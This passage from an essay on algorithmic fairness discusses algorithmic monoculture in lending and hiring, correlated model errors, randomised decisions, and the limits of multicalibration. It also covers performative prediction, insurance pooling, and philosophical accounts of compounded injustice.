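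| How the lenders decide | People all ten refuse | People none refuse |
|--|--|--|
| Independently | 0 | 107 |
| Half of each lender's refusals are shared | 100 | 277 |
| Identically | 200 | 800 |

An auditor who checked one lender at a time would find a refusal rate of 20% at each one. More people also get ten offers when lenders make identical decisions, but someone who needs one loan gains much more from the first offer than from the tenth.

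### Why a single arbitrary refusal may wrong no one

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, trace the best-known objection to monoculture to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, who include Deborah Hellman. The argument starts with a single lender. Suppose its records include a few graduates of one small college who all happened to default, so its program refuses everyone who studied there. This criterion is *arbitrary* in the sense that it does not serve the lender's own aim of making money. The argument then runs as follows:

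1. A lender with an arbitrary criterion pursues its own aims badly, but it does not owe it to applicants to pursue them well.
2. An isolated arbitrary refusal therefore does not wrong the applicant, unless the lender breaks a promise or acts for a bad reason, such as racial prejudice.
3. If many lenders use the same criterion, they shut the same people out of an important part of life, and this requires a justification.
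4. An arbitrary criterion cannot supply one, since it does not even benefit the lenders.
5. Arbitrary exclusion across a whole sector is therefore wrong.

If a criterion does predict default, the lender's profit is at least one reason to use it, but that may not be enough when the exclusion is severe. The objection is therefore mainly about scale, and it applies even if the excluded people share no protected attribute, or have nothing in common at all.

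Sophia Moreau could dispute the first premise, because she thinks adopting a rule carelessly can itself be disrespectful. The argument also makes it hard to say who has wronged Ruth. If no single refusal wrongs her, the tenth lender can say that it did only what the first one did. A regulator, or a supplier that serves all ten lenders, has more control over the pattern of refusals and seems a better target for her complaint.

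### Why loans differ from jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. The second firm hires the runner-up if they share a ranking, or its own favourite of the remaining two if they rank separately. One person goes without a job either way, and if the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being that person.

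Separate rankings do not ensure that people take turns, either. If one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, they hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still unemployed.

This reply is strong when the number of vacancies is fixed, but weaker for loans. Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied algorithms give applicants a better chance if every firm takes everyone above a fixed score, but they object that this assumes extra jobs. Lenders often work this way, however, since a bank can lend to anyone whose estimated risk is below its cut-off. In the example with ten lenders, 200 people get no loan if the lenders decide identically, and almost everyone gets one if they decide independently.

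### How often the same people lose out

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared training data leads to shared failures. Using 1,000 German credit contracts, they trained one model to tell good loans from bad ones and another to predict whether the loan exceeded 2,000. In one version both models learned from the same records, and in the other they learned from separate records drawn from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in the two versions, but the models that shared records more often failed the same person. Most tests on US census data showed the same pattern.

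The results for models that share a general-purpose base model were mixed. When the task was to predict whether celebrities in photographs wore earrings or necklaces, models built on a shared base failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared three systems for each of three tasks, using eleven datasets. In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same item more often than independent errors would explain. Three of the datasets show how large the difference can be:

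| Task | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|--|--|--|--|
| Recognising emotions in faces | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Recognising spoken commands | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Some items are harder than others. Shared failures were more common for faces that human annotators disagreed about, but they also occurred when most or all annotators agreed.

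The best evidence about real applicants comes from the hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues. They obtained 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The company builds a model for each client from how the client's current employees play the games. An applicant's results stay on file for 330 days, so one poor session can affect many applications.

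On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications. If decisions at that rate were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, but 10% were. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and about 21 of them (4%) were rejected from all ten, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent decisions.

The researchers also analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, which probably used a mixture of methods. The share of applicants whom every company turned down was about what we would expect if the companies had decided independently.

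Some of the excess at pymetrics may reflect who keeps applying, because people who find a job usually stop. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a simulation in which 495 models scored 939 randomly chosen applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but people do not apply for every kind of job. When the simulation drew only on models linked to an applicant's own through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

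In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of these people were probably unsuitable for the job, so the figure does not measure unfair rejections. These hiring studies also do not show how often lenders refuse the same people.

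### A group or unlucky individuals

On one view, an ad hoc group suffers discrimination only if its disadvantage is systematic. Repeated rejections can meet this condition only if the people rejected form a group, but the evidence so far is mostly about individuals.

In 2022 tests on census data, Bommasani and colleagues found that shared failures were clearly concentrated on particular individuals but hardly at all on racial groups. This is evidence against race as the main explanation in those data. An ad hoc group could still explain the failures, since the researchers did not look for one.

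Other results involve groups that people can name. For 10.6% of positions at pymetrics, the selection rate for Black applicants was significantly lower than the most selected group's, and less than four fifths of it. Pooling all the positions hid this. Toups and colleagues compared two models that classify skin lesions. Both models failed on the same image 8.2% more often than they would if their errors were independent for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5% less often for the lightest.

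Pymetrics rejected some applicants for every position they applied to, but the researchers did not report how those applicants had played the games. They might share a trait, such as slow reactions, or each might have an unusual combination of traits.

If every firm runs the same program on the same records, the people it rejects form a group in a thin sense, because the program is a rule that picks them out. But if that were enough, every widely used program would create a systematically disadvantaged group. A more useful test would be to search half of the applicants for a short rule that identifies people rejected everywhere, then try the rule on the other half. If it worked there too, it would reveal a group with a consistent disadvantage in hiring. To count as systematically disadvantaged by Cass Sunstein's standard, the group would also need to face similar treatment in other areas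 of life, such as housing or credit.

### Whether better models refuse the same people

Methods that make accurate models agree may also lead them to reject the same people. Suppose two lenders each have a cut-off of 8%, and one uses the scrolling predictor from the earlier example of reconciliation while the other uses the repayment predictor. At first, people the predictors disagree about can get a loan from only one lender. After the lenders reconcile their predictors, both accept the 10,000 slow scrollers with earlier loans and refuse the 5,000 fast scrollers without earlier loans.

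So when lenders agree on applicants' risk, they refuse the same people, at least if their cut-offs are similar and the applicants are not close to those cut-offs. They also accept more of the same people, and in this example twice as many people gain a second offer as lose their only one. The 5,000 who lose their only offer had it only because one lender underestimated their risk.

Competing lenders are unlikely to reconcile their predictors on purpose, but their models may converge anyway. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models make more similar errors, even when different companies built them. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

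Better models do not necessarily help the people every model fails. When one of the commercial systems that Toups and colleagues studied improved, both its rivals had failed on 27% of the cases it used to get wrong, but on only about 10% of the cases it corrected. In one year, Amazon's system corrected 78 cases in a set of texts that both its rivals got wrong, and got 78 new such cases wrong.

Monoculture has one advantage, since a single correction by the supplier reaches all its customers. If ten lenders buy the same score and the supplier corrects its overestimate for slow scrollers, Ruth's chances improve at all ten. Multicalibration would therefore be especially valuable for a supplier with many customers.

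### Randomising some decisions

In 2024, Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued that organisations using machine learning to allocate scarce resources should randomise some of their decisions. Organisations can do this without losing accuracy by choosing at random between equally accurate models.

Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model's only mistake is rejecting the first of them, and another's is rejecting the last. If ten firms all use the first model, they all reject the same qualified person. If each firm tosses a coin to choose between the models, her chance of being rejected by all ten is one in 1,024, and the expected accuracy stays at 99.9%. Researchers who work on multicalibration have tried to remove randomness from scores so that people with identical records get identical results, but here the randomness makes it likely that at least one firm will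 accept her.

Choosing a model at random cannot help anyone whom all the models reject, and it helps only somewhat if most of them do. One applicant in the pymetrics simulation got recommendations from only 52 of the 495 models. If a model drawn at random from all 495 decided each of ten applications, that person would still have about a one in three chance of ten rejections.

A lottery between people with different scores goes further and costs more. Suppose, as before, that a lender earns €80 on a repaid loan and loses €920 on a default. It can fund 100 loans and has 200 applicants, half with a 7% risk of default and half with a 9% risk. If it lends to the safer half, it can expect a profit of €1,000 and seven defaults. If it chooses 100 of the 200 applicants at random, it can expect no profit and eight defaults.

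The safer applicants can object that they are better qualified and have lost a loan they were certain to get. The philosopher John Broome holds that when something can't be divided, each person's chance of getting it should be proportional to the strength of their claim. Jain, Creel and Wilson rely on this view. Hedden and Raghavan doubt it, and suggest that fairness may require giving a job to the person with the strongest claim. They add that a lottery can be further from Broome's ideal than no lottery. If two candidates should have chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the stronger one outright is closer to that than tossing a coin.

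The strength of this objection depends on how accurate the scores are. If a lender's estimate for slow scrollers can be six percentage points too high, a two-point difference between applicants is weak evidence that one is better qualified.

A lender that randomises also learns how often people it would otherwise refuse repay. Suppose it lends to 100 randomly chosen slow scrollers with a score of 10%. If the score is right, the lender can expect to lose €2,000. If their true risk is 4%, it can expect to earn €4,000. It will also probably discover that the score is too high, because a true risk of 10% would produce four or fewer defaults only about 2% of the time.

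Hedden and Raghavan think this failure to explore may be the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their simulations, people who always chose what looked best were less likely to identify the better of two options when they all had the same information than when they learned in separate groups.

### Requiring different models

A regulator could instead require a variety of algorithms. Creel and Hellman have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

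Variety does not have to reduce accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when firms all adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even if that algorithm is more accurate for any single firm. This is because separate judgements can contain more information than a shared one. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and found that varied models chose better people than a single model of equal accuracy. A model that averaged all the firms' estimates did slightly better still, but if every firm used that average, they would again all reject the same people.

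Variety can also lead to worse decisions if it means using weaker models. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each AI company rather than a random mixture of old and new ones. The random mixture reduced the share of people who got no interview only a little further, so buying from different suppliers may not be enough.

Variety would also hurt some applicants. When all firms used the same language model, the people who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because several firms wanted them. With that shared model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one. When firms chose at random, they were about seven times as likely, which favours people with time to keep applying.

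### Protecting individuals

One way to apply the earlier proposal to protect individuals instead of groups would be to give applicants a human review after a set number of automated refusals.

In the ten-lender example where half of each lender's refusals are shared, reviewing every refusal would take 2,000 reviews. If people got a review only after their fifth refusal, about 102 would get one, including all 100 whom every lender refuses. The models would stay the same, so this would mainly take reviewers' time, and no better-qualified applicant would have to enter a lottery.

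However, someone would have to count the refusals. Toups and colleagues point out that firms often cannot see one another's decisions and no single firm is responsible for the overall pattern. In the United States, large employers' reports to the government contain only aggregated data. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that agencies could obtain records from hiring-software suppliers, which can track the same applicant across employers. Such records would need strict limits, because lenders who could see them might treat four earlier refusals as a reason for a fifth.

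Human reviewers can also repeat one another's mistakes. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with the two models for skin lesions, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did. A review is therefore more useful if it adds information the programs did not have. Ruth might have relatives who would help with a missed payment, which would be a good reason to reconsider. If all ten lenders had estimated her risk correctly and she had nothing to add, the review would probably end in another refusal.

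## Which harms remain when predictions are accurate

Suppose the scores from Ruth's lender are perfectly multicalibrated over every group that a rule could define using the features the lender records. Ruth can then no longer complain that the lender overlooked a group in its records whose members default less often than their scores imply. She may still have a complaint about what the lender counts as a default or how it uses her score.

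### Outcomes that carry an injustice or measure the wrong thing

An algorithm can discriminate because its training data already favour some people, or because it adds bias while learning from the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to limit only the bias added during learning. They call "unfair" data the most important aspect of algorithmic fairness that their approach does not address. Multicalibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, so if the records are biased, even a predictor that matches them perfectly will reproduce the bias.

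Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that used a program to select students in the 1980s. The program learned from past admission decisions by staff who were biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and it reproduced that bias. A multicalibrated program would have reproduced it more exactly, by predicting how often the staff used to admit people from each group.

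Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives the example of an employer that predicts success at work from managers' reviews. Suppose 60% of the women and 60% of the men do the job well, but biased managers give good reviews to only 45% of the women. A predictor that gives women an average score of 0.45 matches the reviews but underestimates the share of women who do the job well by 15 percentage points. An auditor who has only the reviews cannot find this error, no matter how many groups she checks.

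Sometimes the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, mentions a hospital that uses patients' expected health costs to decide who gets extra care. White patients are likely to use more health care than others who are equally sick, so even correct cost predictions favor them. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this kind of mismatch among the recurring shortcomings of systems that make decisions by predicting what individuals will do. A lender can make the same mistake by recording a default whenever a payment is 30 days late, which treats a borrower whose employer paid her late the same as one who never pays again.

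### Records that hide the people who would repay

A lender may also know too little about a group to see the differences within it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the only feature available is membership in a disadvantaged community. A predictor that gives every member the community's average is then perfectly multicalibrated, and the lender may refuse them all. In a milder case, the lender has made too few loans in the community to learn finer distinctions.

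A lender may deny people loans because their records lack detail, even if their group is no riskier than any other. Suppose 100 applicants have long credit histories and 100 have almost none, and ten people in each group would default. The lender can use the long histories to separate 50 people with a 4% risk from 50 with a 16% risk, but it estimates a 10% risk for everyone with a short history. All these estimates are correct, but if the lender approves only people with a risk below 8%, it makes 50 loans to people with long histories and none to the others, although 90 people in each group would repay.

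Eidelson gives a reason to expect this pattern among disadvantaged groups. Members of these groups who would do well tend to have less in common with other successful people, and more in common with unsuccessful ones, which makes them harder to identify with a predictor. Collecting more data about applicants could help, but it would reduce their privacy.

### From a small difference in risk to a refusal

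Even when scores are correct, a small difference between two people's scores can make a disproportionate difference to the decisions about them. Legal scholars, including Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer, have begun to study cases in which a small change in someone's data greatly changes the result. Any cut-off guarantees that such cases can occur. A lender that earns €80 on a repaid loan and loses €920 on a default will refuse applicants whose risk of default is above 8%. It can expect to earn €1 on an applicant with a 7.9% risk and to lose €1 on one with an 8.1% risk. A difference of €2 in the lender's expected profit therefore decides whether an applicant gets the loan.

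Charging riskier people more can soften this effect. If the lender charged the riskier applicant about €1.09 more, it would break even on her too. But the charge can also exaggerate the difference in risk, as when the electricity company demanded a €1,000 deposit to cover an expected loss of €50.

Whether someone benefits from an accurate score depends on what the organisation uses it for. Thomsen compares a hospital program that tells malignant tumours from benign ones with a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. A patient wants the right answer, because she could die of an untreated malignant tumour and would suffer needlessly from treatment for a benign one. A prisoner who hopes for parole wants a low-risk score whether or not it is right. Most loan applicants want the same, so those whose risk a lender understates have nothing to gain from a correction.

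The Tay-Sachs example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is persuasive because a genomics company's customer wants to know her own risk. Following the true probability serves her, even if, as they accept, more Ashkenazi customers get a false alarm. If a life insurer used the same figure to set her premium, the figure would be just as accurate, but she might wish nobody had calculated it.

Some applicants benefit from a correct refusal. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria so that more Black applicants qualify. If many of the new borrowers then lost their homes or went bankrupt, they could end up worse off than if the bank had turned them down.

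### Decisions that bring about what they predict

The lender's decision can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the lender charges more interest to people with a higher predicted risk of default. If it predicts that 10% of slow scrollers will default, their payments are low enough that only 10% do. If it predicts 20%, their payments are higher and 20% default. Either prediction is correct once the lender acts on it, so multicalibration gives no reason to prefer the lower one, even though it leads to half as many defaults.

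Social scientists have worried about predictions that influence outcomes since at least the 1920s, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a public forecast can make itself false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can efficiently find multicalibrated predictors even in this setting. But a predictor found this way may be very bad.

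In Perdomo's example, nobody has any distinguishing features, and the forecast affects the outcome. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast, and if the forecast is higher, the probability is one point below it. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, because the two errors cancel out. But her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and her mean squared error is about 0.25. If she always forecast 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and her mean squared error would be about 0.01.

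If the event were default, one forecast would lead half the borrowers to default. Under the other, a forecast of 0%, only one in a hundred would default. The first forecast is still slightly better calibrated, because the second is off by one percentage point. Perdomo chose these numbers to make the problem as stark as possible, and scores affect real borrowers less strongly. But the example shows that a lender cannot judge a predictor only by comparing its scores with later outcomes.

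*Making a Murderer* describes a similar danger in criminal justice, where a risk score can affect how severe a sentence is, and the sentence can affect whether the person offends again. Researchers may miss this if they test the score only against records of what defendants later did. A lender could detect this kind of effect by offering the lower interest rate to a random sample of people with high scores and counting how many default.

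### How correcting scores creates groups to act on

Multicalibration can fail to prevent harm, and it can also cause harm by correcting an error that favoured a group.

Suppose another lender receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from slow scrollers. Each slow scroller has a true default probability of 0.30, and everyone else has 0.20. If the lender ignores scrolling, it can give everyone a score of 0.22, which is right on average. The lender earns €100 on a repaid loan and loses €300 on a default, so its cut-off is a default probability of 0.25 and it accepts everyone.

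If the class of groups contains both slow scrollers and everyone else, multicalibration with a tolerance below 0.05 requires the lender to distinguish between the two groups.

| | One score for everyone | Multicalibrated scores |
|--|--|--|
| Slow scrollers' score | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Other applicants' score | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Loans made | 1,000 | 800 |
| People refused who would have repaid | 0 | 140 |
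| Lender's expected profit | €12,000 | €16,000 |

The lender misjudged both groups when it used a single score, but it refused nobody. Using a separate score for each group corrects both errors and leads the lender to refuse every slow scroller, including 140 who would repay. They lose loans because the original error was in their favour. When the earlier lender corrected its scores for night-shift workers, 92 people who would repay gained loans and nobody lost one.

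Any correction to a calibrated predictor can make some people worse off. If a score is right on average for everyone who has it but too high for some of them, it must be too low for others. Whether those others lose anything from the correction depends on where the cut-off lies.

A richer class of groups can protect some of the people whom a simpler one exposed to harm. Suppose half the slow scrollers have new phones and a risk of 0.22, while the other half have old phones and a risk of 0.38. If the class includes combinations of scrolling and phone, the lender accepts the 100 people with new phones and refuses only the 100 with old ones. But it can now also treat people with old phones differently. If it adjusts its interest rates to risk as well, each distinction it adds to avoid misjudging people can produce another group with its own rate.

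Multicalibration applies only to the scores, so the lender could keep lending to everyone and accept €4,000 less profit. It had been subsidising slow scrollers without knowing it, but after the correction it would have to do so deliberately, and its shareholders may question the decision.

### Sharing risk in insurance

Insurance depends on people with different risks sharing the cost of their losses. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 1,000 customers have expected claims of €600 a year, and the other 900 have expected claims of €300. Leaving aside other costs and profit, an annual premium of €330 per customer covers all expected claims. If the insurer learns to tell the two groups apart and charges customers their own group's expected claims, each of the 100 pays €270 more a year and each of the 900 pays €30 less.

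Hellman discusses Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who wants life insurance. The abuse makes Amy more likely to die in the coming year, and leaving her abuser would not remove the danger, since women who leave are at particular risk of being killed. An insurer that charges Amy more has predicted her risk correctly, but Hellman thinks it should charge her the average premium. The insurer could cover the cost by charging all its customers slightly more.

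One insurer would struggle to do this alone. In the example, a rival could offer the 900 low-risk customers a premium of €300. If half of them left, the remaining 550 customers would pay €181,500 in premiums and have expected claims of €195,000. The insurer would have to raise its common premium to about €355, and more low-risk customers would leave. Hellman therefore thinks a law may be necessary, and cites a 2015 count of 42 American states that had banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

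Legislators could write those laws because they could name the people they wanted to protect. They cannot write such a law for a group that exists only in an insurer's predictor. Even a named group may need more than a ban on asking one question on a form. If hospital visits and sudden changes of address identify many victims of abuse, a predictor that is multicalibrated over those features has to reflect their higher risk, even if it has no data on the abuse itself.

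A limit on how far premiums may differ would protect both victims of abuse and groups that no one has named. But it would apply whatever the reason for a person's high risk. In car insurance, a careful driver with little money would help pay the claims of reckless drivers as well as those of people who work at night.

### Compounded injustice

Amy's case also raises the question of where a risk comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* asks whether people who work with data need only make it accurate and representative, or must also care about what accurate data perpetuates. Hellman believes they must also care about this. She says an organisation *compounds* an injustice if it uses the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason to make a victim worse off. Compounding an injustice counts against a decision, though other reasons may outweigh it.

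She applies the idea to Darnell, who earns little because employers have discriminated against him as a Black man. A lender hopes to be fairer by replacing income with credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have damaged his credit and his health, and low pay may have made him less likely to marry. Better measurement would correct a biased review, but it cannot help Darnell if his risk really is higher. A rich class of groups may hurt him, because the algorithm searches every combination of features and can infer his low income from the remaining ones after the lender has deleted it.

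Hellman adds that a lender could use the same tools to look for features that predict repayment just as well but are less influenced by past injustice. The lender would have to build this goal into the algorithm, because selecting for accuracy alone does not favor these features over others that predict equally well.

Hellman's account can protect an ad hoc group, since the group need not be socially salient. If many applicants have old phones because employers underpaid them, refusing loans to people with old phones may compound that injustice. Hellman requires the lender to have good reason to believe this, but not to be certain. A lender often has such reason for race and sex, but probably nobody has studied why having an old phone or scrolling a certain way predicts default.

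### Eidelson's objection

Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. He thinks two other concerns explain most of the unease about cases like Amy's. The first, which he calls *prioritarian regard*, is that burdening her is worse because she is already badly off through no fault of her own, whatever the cause. The second is that by adjusting its prices for domestic abuse, an insurer may seem to accept the abuse as normal.

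Eidelson imagines a state that uses a personality test to predict violence and decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner scores badly because childhood abuse affected his personality. The state has no interest in the abuse itself, and the personality trait would matter just as much in a world without child abuse. He concludes that the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

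Similarly, income would help predict default even in a just society, so a lender that uses it isn't necessarily exploiting discrimination against Darnell. Hellman has replied to Eidelson that there is a wrong here regardless of what the decision expresses, and that their intuitions may differ. Eidelson's argument weakens the charge that the lender is complicit in what employers did, but it doesn't reduce Darnell's loss, which is still a reason against the refusal under prioritarian regard.

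Eidelson's objection to accurate selection concerns *patterned inequality*, in which advantages follow race, gender or another socially salient identity. Such patterns confirm stereotypes, concentrate disadvantage in isolated communities, and lead other people to see that disadvantage as normal. People who had fewer opportunities in the past will on average do worse on whatever an employer measures. Choosing the best candidates therefore continues the pattern, and would do so even if the employer's predictions were perfect.

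This is a strong objection to relying on accuracy alone, but it offers little to Ruth because it is about the effects of a pattern across society, not a wrong to the person refused. Eidelson accepts that anti-discrimination law will leave out some people who are just as badly off, because helping them would not change the pattern. Slow scrollers would be left out in this way unless slow scrolling correlates with a salient identity.

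### Whether people have a right to accurate predictions

A defender of multicalibration could reply that lenders owe people accurate predictions, whoever gains or loses by them. In the example with 200 slow scrollers, this argument is strong for the other 800 applicants, because the common score of 0.22 overstated their risk by two percentage points. If the cut-off had been 0.21, the lender would have refused all 800 because it had averaged their risk with the slow scrollers'.

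In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar and Stone defend part of this reply. They argue that a model that performs worse for systematically disadvantaged groups is open to moral criticism apart from the effects of the decisions people make with it. They hold the engineers who build the model responsible for this, whether or not the decision or its outcome is just. Their theory does not establish a right to accuracy for everyone, and slow scrollers might not count as systematically disadvantaged.

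Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that calibration has this kind of moral importance, arguing that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias. The same optimism from an interviewer may go with different success rates in different groups of candidates, and people would not conclude from this alone that she is unfair. If he is right, anyone who demands calibration from a program has to explain why the program is different. One possible answer is that a lender can check a program's scores against thousands of outcomes and easily correct them, while an interviewer cannot do this with her own judgments.

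The claim that lenders owe people accurate predictions is most convincing when a lender overstates someone's risk and denies her a loan as a result. The claim is odd when applied to slow scrollers with a risk of 0.30, who lost their loans because the lender corrected its estimate. A duty to predict accurately also would not settle what the lender may do with the prediction. For example, a doctor owes her patient a correct diagnosis, but that duty does not give the patient's employer a right to act on it.

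### How multicalibration affects each complaint

The philosophical accounts of what is wrong with disadvantaging a group therefore give different verdicts on a perfectly multicalibrated predictor.

| Account | Effect on the wrong | Why |
|--|--|--|
| Individual harm | Reduces it for some people, worsens it for others | Overstated risks fall and understated risks rise |
| Group identity | Leaves or worsens it | The lender draws up more profiles without consent |
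| Disrespect | Reduces it | The lender has looked for its mistakes, but may still be careless about what it does to people |
| Social salience | Mostly leaves it | An accurate score does not change a group's place in society |
| Lost control | Usually worsens it | More combinations of features can affect a decision |
| Arbitrary exclusion | Removes the arbitrariness, may leave the exclusion | Lenders stop using criteria that predict nothing, but may all use those that do |
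| Compounded injustice | Leaves or worsens it | The predictor finds the effects of past injustice more reliably |

On the harm-based account, the lender has to consider who gains and loses from each correction, and how much it matters to them. A small rise in the score of someone who urgently needs a loan may outweigh a large fall in the score of someone with other offers, but multicalibration measures only the size of the error. Thomsen adds that unequal treatment can humiliate people or lead others to look down on them.

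Accurate predictions resolve much of the complaint about disrespect, as long as the class combines people's repayment records with their other features. But the lender can only consider choices it has recorded.

The conflict with people's control over their lives is harder to avoid. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that citizens must be able to anticipate which variables the authorities will use as predictors, and to act to avoid them. She writes about law enforcement, but a borrower has a similar interest. To plan around a lender's predictors, Ruth would have to keep track of tens of thousands of combinations of features that describe her. Multicalibration does improve one of the four qualities Wachter wants in a criterion, a proven link to what the decision is about. A lender that used only a few well-known features would make it easier for people to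 plan, but would misjudge more of them.

Whether accurate predictions end arbitrary exclusion depends on why lenders refuse the same people. If the lenders all relied on a coincidence in old data, correcting the error removes both the bad criterion and the refusals. If they all refuse people who scroll slowly because those people do default more often, the same people still cannot borrow, and the lenders can now cite profit as a reason.

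Accurate scores could even help make an ad hoc group socially salient. A real difference in one lender's data is more likely than a chance error to recur in a landlord's or an employer's. If slow scrolling does predict missed payments, landlords and phone companies may discover it too. Slow scrollers would then meet the same suspicion in several parts of their lives, and each organisation could show that its scores were accurate.
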